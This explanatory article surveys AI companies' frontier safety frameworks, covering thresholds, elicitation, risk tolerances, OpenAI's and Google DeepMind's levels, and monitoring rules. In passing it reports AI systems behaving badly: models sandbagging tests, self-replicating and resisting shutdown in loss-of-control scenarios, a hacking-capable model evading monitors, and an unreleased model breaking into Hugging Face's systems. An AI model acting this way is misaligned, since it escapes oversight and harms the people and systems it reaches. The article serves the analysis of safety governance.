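# Safety commitments in AI companies' frontier frameworks: how if-then promises are written, checked and scored

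## What is a frontier safety framework, and who has published one?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, often called frontier models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that once a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place or stop.

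"Severe" means harm on the scale of a disaster. Version 2 of OpenAI's document defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies twice a year.

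### What the documents contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, base their description of a complete framework on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In such a framework, a company first describes how it looks for risks, including ones nobody has listed yet. It then states how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model is getting close to the limit. Next, it describes its safeguards, and finally its governance, including who makes decisions and who checks the decision-makers.

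Some published frameworks are incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked twelve companies' documents for nine elements in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine define capability thresholds, nine say when the company would halt deployment, and eight say when it would halt development. The elements that could force a company to give up a product are less common. The tally is also generous, because it counts a passage however weak its commitment is. For example, Nvidia gets credit for a halting condition because its document mentions "mechanisms to pause development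 when necessary".

A framework covers models that do not exist yet. It sets out which tests a new model must go through and what must follow a worrying result. A model card (some companies say "system card") comes later, around the time of one model's release, and reports what the developer tested, how the model scored and which safeguards were added. Checking whether a company kept its commitments requires both documents.

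A framework is a company policy, not a law. The company writes it, picks the thresholds and can rewrite them. That distinction has been less clear since 2025, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law lists topics a framework must address but largely lets the company decide how to address them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an arrangement that trusts companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed California. Anthropic now has two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

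### Where the idea came from

METR proposed the form in 2023, when it still went by the name ARC Evals. A responsible scaling policy, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable. METR wanted five things in such a policy:

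- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs;
- a response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the company is doing what it said.

The policy was attractive because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on it. Development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue if they did not. METR conceded that this works only if the evaluations are accurate. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and said it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. METR foresaw that rivals might rush ahead, too. If a developer judged others' scaling to be unacceptably risky and had exhausted other remedies, it might in some scenarios continue as well, provided it told its staff,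 its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

METR had been consulting companies before it published, and the first policy actually came out a week earlier than the proposal. Anthropic (2023) released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The most notable part, in the company's own account, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. (Anthropic has since given up the unilateral form of that promise.)

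OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category had four levels. For CBRN, "low" meant a model about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. "Medium" meant real help to experts, and "high" meant that someone with an introductory biology course could create a threat, or that an expert could develop a new one. At "critical", anyone could create a known threat, or an expert could develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release only models at medium or below after safeguards, and could further develop only those at high or below.

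Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and built it around Critical Capability Levels. That brought the number of detailed policies to three by the time governments took up the idea, as METR noted that August.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations each pledged in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Three companies had already published one.

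The commitments on thresholds are fairly demanding. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close a model was to them, and to explain how they had chosen them, with specific examples. They also promised to have processes for developing and deploying a model further only if they judged the remaining risk to be below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds.

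The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. A signatory may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes the final decision. According to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but no one is appointed to do so.

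Some frameworks still fall short of the Seoul commitments. METR found no condition for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four companies signed the commitments. It also found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, though the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds.

### Who has published, and who has not

Ten of the sixteen original signatories have published a framework, and so have Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined the commitments later. METR compared these twelve companies' frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues scored them. The risk areas below come from the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

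| Company | Framework | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| Cohere (Canada) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattack |
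| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Magic (a US coding start-up) | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattack; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy |
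| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattack; CBRN; persuasion; large-scale discrimination |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

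Several of these texts have since changed. METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but in December 2026 Anthropic's page lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. Google DeepMind moved to version 3.1 in April 2026. That same month, Meta published version 2 under a new title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control. OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, and xAI's text of August 2025 were still the latest when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

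METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing by about the end of 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in June 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still had not published a framework. METR's list is the latest evidence for the other four. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are not signatories, have no framework either.

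Three of the six are Chinese, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* observed in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The same article noted that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a signatory, had published a risk management framework. A company without a framework may still take precautions. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A framework might require that kind of step, but the company had made no prior statement that outsiders could use to judge whether two weeks was enough.

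### The usual risk areas

The main worry about weapons is that a model could supply expertise. In its 2023 proposal, METR argued that a person with enough biological training could probably build a dangerous bioweapon already, and that a model able to walk a novice through the laboratory protocols would spread that ability widely. The developer would then need restrictions that stop users from getting such help, and security good enough that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the restrictions. Biological and chemical weapons get the most attention. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats as a category in the beta of its framework, but no longer does in version 2.

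Events have moved fastest in cyberattacks. The concern is a model that finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, has a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, some for under $50 a run.

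Automated AI research causes harm indirectly. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors, so that other dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has safeguards ready. OpenAI's beta framework warned that fully autonomous research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

Loss of control covers models that act against their developers' intentions and resist correction. Companies divide up this risk differently. Google DeepMind writes of misalignment and Magic of autonomous replication, while Naver and xAI use the term "loss of control". METR's early version of the scenario was a model that acquires resources, copies itself and adapts to obstacles until shutting it down becomes impractical. Because the model itself is a source of the danger, training it to refuse bad requests from users does not address the problem.

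### Finding out what a model can do

A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it. A capability evaluation may be a set of expert-level biology questions, a hacking exercise, or a trial in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. Since thorough tests are expensive, companies tend to screen models first. Microsoft's framework calls for a cheaper "leading indicator" assessment, repeated at least every six months, and a deeper one for any model that shows frontier capabilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework called for a preliminary check, followed by a comprehensive assessment if, for example, the model's effective compute (training computation, counting gains from better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

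A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers, and a user may later find a prompt that gets round the refusals. Elicitation means bringing out the model's full ability. Testers train the model further so that it stops refusing, and sometimes train it on the task itself. They also write better prompts, let the model run code or search the web, and allow it more computing time per problem. The goal is to match what a realistic attacker could achieve, which is more if the company plans to release the weights, because anyone could then retrain the model. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also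 warns that a model may deliberately underperform when tested.

Weak elicitation therefore favours the company, because the model looks safer and appears not to have crossed any threshold. Only seven of METR's twelve documents contain a commitment on elicitation, and these vary in strength. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to test models without safety training and named the minimum fine-tuning it would do. Google DeepMind said in version 3.0 that it would "seek to equip" the model with suitable tools. G42 allows itself to presume that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This is a sensible way for a company behind the frontier to save effort, but it makes G42's result depend on how hard evaluators tried to elicit the other model's capabilities.

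Because each company chooses its own thresholds and largely judges its own results, outsiders began to score the frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the hope is to show which commitments are feasible and to put some reputational pressure on companies that do not make them.

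## How does an if-then commitment work?

Most frameworks center on conditional promises called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His condition, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help.

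If a model can do that, the company needs the two protections METR had asked for: restrictions that a determined user cannot get around, and security that keeps the weights from terrorists. A company that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, before the model had the capability.

The example has a condition, a required safeguard and a fallback. To use it, a company also needs a test of whether the model meets the condition and another of whether the safeguard works. Finally, it needs a reason to think the safeguard is enough for this capability, which depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept.

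### Why promise in advance?

Karnofsky's main argument builds on METR's point that a conditional promise can unite people who disagree about the danger. People who expect the tripwire capability soon will expect the promise to produce important safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come will expect the promise to require little more than running some tests.

The promise also helps with planning. Test designers know which capability to test for. A company that expects the capability in three years knows when its security and user restrictions must be ready, and can hire accordingly. Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete on safeguards if they could not release powerful models without them, and that regulators would later adopt the commitments that had proved practical.

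The agreement is only partial, because both sides still have to settle which test result meets the condition, and the person who expects danger soon will want a more sensitive test. Karnofsky listed several limits of the approach in 2024, before reassessing it in 2026. Like METR, he expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. He also thought the format was unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to respond to problems as they appear.

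### Testing for the condition

The ideal test for Karnofsky's tripwire would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody could run that experiment. In a safer version, participants carry out the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat service. This shows where expert advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for automated tests, but it doesn't test any actual model. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

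The cheap tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot coach a novice through months of laboratory work, which is harder. A model that passes might be dangerous, or it might have memorised similar questions from its training data, so the company has to pay for a harder test or assume that the model has the capability.

### Matching safeguards to capabilities

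*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between capabilities and safeguards in terms borrowed from older industries. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how large a risk is. It is usually a model's score on a capability test, but it can also be something outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Each KRI threshold has a matching KCI threshold, and if the KRI reaches the first, the safeguards must reach the second.

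In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The company must then protect the model's weights to level 3 on an existing security scale, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. That limit is the risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. Campos and colleagues would like companies to state it as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept a numerical chance of a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

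Any two of risk tolerance, capability level and safeguards determine the third. A tolerance and a capability level set the minimum safeguards, while a tolerance and fixed safeguards set the most capable model the company can have. Campos and colleagues think the second case is more realistic, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks. A company that has chosen its capability levels and safeguards has accepted some level of risk, even if it never states one. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly stated its tolerance. When a tolerance is unstated, outsiders have little chance of working it out or noticing if it rises.

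Ideally, regulators would set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The European Union's Code of Practice lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable but requires it to define measurable risk tiers in advance. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that defining the tiers in advance prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

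Some safeguards are easier to measure than others. For misuse, Campos and colleagues suggest counting the conversations each month in which users "jailbreak" the model, or get past its restrictions. For theft of the model's weights, they suggest security levels that outside auditors confirm. A model that might cause harm on its own needs what they call assurance processes, which produce positive evidence that it will not. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for large language models, so a commitment about loss of control may require a safeguard that does not exist yet.

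*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed test for misuse safeguards. Experts write harmful requests, and a paid "red team" tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many hours each member spends per successful request. It then estimates how long real novices would keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time. Safeguards reduce the risk by making misuse take longer, so that more people give up before they succeed. Measuring this time is more informative than measuring the share of requests blocked, because a blocked user can rephrase the request and try again.

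If the required safeguard is not ready, Campos and colleagues would pause development until it is. A safeguard can also fail after release, when thousands of people are looking for ways around it. In the example Clymer and colleagues give, a hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working and fixes any serious weakness within a month, or else restricts access to the model. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, risk exceeded the limit three months after the discovery of a method that defeated all the safeguards. A month was fast enough in that case, but would be too slow if users could cause the harm within days.

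### Why companies chose capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds better in principle, because harm is what society cares about. Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers, for example by setting the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons. With capability thresholds, it could easily accept very different levels of risk from the two without realising it. UK nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds, treating a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

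Capability thresholds have the advantage that companies can test for them. To estimate risk, a company must also know how many people would attempt an attack, how competent they are and how well society would defend itself. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies understand their models while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. A company with only a capability threshold also never has to say how many deaths it would accept.

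Capability thresholds can misstate danger because capability and risk can change at different rates. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future laboratory trial in which a model improved novices' performance fivefold. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so a threshold based on the fivefold figure alone could overstate the danger. Thresholds can also understate danger. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that two capabilities may each look tolerable when tested separately but be dangerous together.

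Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the triggers for day-to-day decisions. They would not base a decision on risk estimates alone, partly because a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to underestimate its risk. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person produces the total.

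### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose twenty groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each has a 0.01% chance of success unaided, and a 0.2% chance with help from a model without safeguards. The company tolerates at most a 1% chance per year of a successful attack.

Without the model, the yearly risk is 20 × 0.01%, or 0.2%. With it, the risk is 20 × 0.2%, or about 4%. To bring that down to 1%, the average chance per group must fall to 1% ÷ 20, or 0.05%.

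Now suppose that the safeguards stop a share *b* of the groups from getting the model's help. Those groups carry on unaided, with their original 0.01% chance. The requirement is then:

*b* × 0.01% + (1 − *b*) × 0.2% = 0.05%

This gives *b* = 0.15 ÷ 0.19, so the safeguards must block about 79% of assisted attempts. In Campos and colleagues' terms, a test result that implies a 0.2% success rate is the KRI threshold, and a 79% block rate is the KCI threshold. If the company could block only 60%, the yearly risk would be about 1.7%, and the fallback would apply.

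The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Share of assisted attempts to block |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 5 groups a year | 0% |
| 40 groups a year | 92% |
| 100 groups a year | 100% |
| Success rate with the model is 0.1% | 56% |
| Success rate with the model is 0.4% | 90% |
| Tolerance is 0.5% a year | 92% |
| Tolerance covers only the risk the model adds | 74% |

The company could release the model with no safeguards if there were five groups, but a hundred groups would use up the whole tolerance even without the model. The number of attempts is also one of the hardest inputs to measure. There has been only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, according to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. For the article, two experts estimated how many Americans would be able to misuse viral genomes,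 and their answers ranged from tens of thousands to under a hundred. How many of those people would ever try is a further guess.

The model may also change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: attackers succeed more often, launch more attacks, and can target larger and better-defended victims. The invented example includes only the first effect. If the model led ten more groups to make attempts, the safeguards would have to block 88% of attempts instead of 79%.

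The success rate with the model is somewhat easier to study because laboratory trials can measure parts of it, though not the release of a weapon or the chance that the police intervene. The estimate of the block rate depends on whether the red team is at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The tolerance also needs a definition. Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds to an existing danger, but they note that the starting level is unclear when rival companies' models are already in use.

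A real calculation has the same problems. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He imagines AI that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them plan the attack. In his model, the number of people able to engineer such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%.

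A company with a 1% tolerance could not tell from this whether it needed safeguards, because the central estimate is almost exactly at the limit and the range extends far to either side. Eleven reviewers of Righetti's report, a mix of subject experts and forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 0.6%, which is below the limit. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey on the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put that risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain capabilities. The two studies cover different events, so their figures need not match. Still, reasonable estimates fall on both sides of a limit that a company might plausibly choose.

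This is a good reason not to let such a calculation decide a release, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge when they call their own version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is still useful for finding where people disagree. Two experts who argue over whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about the model and differ only on how many people would attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make errors easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know it needs correcting.

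### Safety margins and repeated tests

A company that built its safeguards to block exactly 79% of attempts would be relying on every one of those guesses. Blocking 90% instead would lower the yearly risk in the example to about 0.6%, which leaves some room for error.

Companies can also leave a margin on the capability side, which Karnofsky calls a buffer. The safeguards become mandatory when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. This matters because dangerous abilities can appear sooner than expected, and some protections, such as strong security for model weights, take a long time to build. Campos and colleagues propose that companies predict, before the final training run, which thresholds the next model is likely to cross, so that the safeguards are ready in time.

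The buffer has to cover whatever capabilities the model could gain between tests, so its size should depend on how often the company tests. Campos and colleagues want companies to retest on two schedules. One follows the growth in effective training compute, since a model improves as it trains. The other follows the calendar, because a finished model can become more capable when people find better prompts or connect it to new tools. Safeguards also need repeated testing, since attackers share the methods that work.

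A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, so some critics object that no test can show that a capability is absent. Karnofsky accepts this and thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. But a company can promise to apply the safeguards even when test results are inconclusive. To avoid the expense of the safeguards, it then has to show that its model falls clearly short of the capability.

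A company that applies safeguards unless it can rule a capability out must say in advance what would count as ruling it out. If it demanded certainty, every model would trigger the safeguards, and if it left the standard vague, it could declare any model safe. There will also be false alarms, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A false alarm is much harder to accept when the required action is a halt to development than when it is an extra filter or better security. A halt could last indefinitely if the company can never settle the doubt.

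## How do companies word their thresholds and the actions these require?

Companies define the thresholds in their if-then commitments differently. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. Meta's 2025 framework starts with a catastrophe and works back to the model's role in it, while xAI limits how often its model may answer forbidden questions. Depending on the company, crossing a threshold may halt development, block a release or only start a review.

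### Which versions apply

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to still be in force, although the company has announced a rewrite. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking ability, just after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment.

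OpenAI does not seem to have replaced version 2. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) still judged Astra by version 2's definition of critical hacking ability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes how the company currently contains and monitors its models, but it is not a third version.

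OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the second document in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

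Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was still the newest version the company listed in late July. As of June 2026, Meta's latest text was from April 2026 and xAI's was from August 2025.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk only if the risk passes five tests:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
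- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the danger.
- It is severe, meaning that it could plausibly lead to deaths or damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm.
- It is net new, meaning that the same people could not cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

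These tests leave out some grave dangers. OpenAI now treats nuclear and radiological threats as a "Research Category", which has no High or Critical level, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that much of the problem needs a response from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part.

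In each of the three remaining categories, the High level marks a significant increase in an existing kind of danger, and the Critical level marks a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, without human help |
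| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up |

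OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release of a similar model does not lower the assessed risk. OpenAI considers competitors later, when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

The fivefold speed-up is the most exactly defined of these thresholds. A model is Critical if a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, takes one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies that the 2024 figure was about twenty weeks. At that pace, three generations would arrive during the three months or so needed to confirm that the speed-up was lasting. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the "superhuman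 research-scientist agent", which could trigger the threshold earlier but has no numerical definition.

OpenAI requires strong security for a model rated High in any of the three categories. This is the only requirement for self-improvement. A High rating in cybersecurity, or in biology and chemistry, also requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model to outsiders. Cybersecurity is the only category for which the table of requirements adds safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, and these must be ready before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's reason is that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the monitoring that the company uses to manage every other risk.

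Critical requirements apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this lets the company end the halt by writing the standard, though a separate clause requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough during development. Version 2 of the framework contains no Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) interprets version 2 as requiring safeguards even for internal deployment.

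At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on that. It promises to choose a measure and a passing score for each safeguard, but it can choose new ones for each release. Its lists of possible safeguards are only illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay that otherwise finds version 2 better organised than its predecessor, says the passages on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance", so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is less fair of the halt, but it is fair of the safeguards, because two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough.

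People at OpenAI also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a crossing. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and any other evidence, then makes a judgement or orders deeper tests. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

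A model's behaviour can trigger the rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026, unlike those in version 2. When a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, automated monitors watch the activity and alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This pause clause is much more specific than anything in version 2 because it sets a trigger, a deadline and a rule for doubtful cases, although it stops a particular activity and not the development of the model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

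### Google DeepMind's capability and security levels

Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). For each type of risk, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. A model with those abilities has reached the CCL. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

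Each CCL has a recommended security level for the model's weights. The levels follow a scale that ranks security by the kind of attacker it can stop, developed by the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of specific measures. It has also added its own level, 2+, for security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Critical Capability Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
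|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
| Machine-learning research acceleration 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
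| Machine-learning research automation 1 | Can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind's reasons for these levels include the drawbacks of security as well as the danger. It accepts that a model with strong hacking skills might attract well-resourced state attackers, but recommends only level 2+ because automated defences may adapt and stricter security would slow innovation. It recommends level 4 for full research automation, even if this substantially hinders innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to build far more capable ones. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially faster", whereas OpenAI specifies one fifth. The test for full automation is fairly clear, but it includes a cost condition, so a system that could replace a whole team at ten times the expense would not meet it.

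Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each CCL, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. This is the buffer that Karnofsky proposed. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response plan. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may respond by raising the alert threshold.

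Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify further, must agree. For research automation and misalignment, the same process covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security infrastructure. In both cases, development can continue without these deployment safeguards in place.

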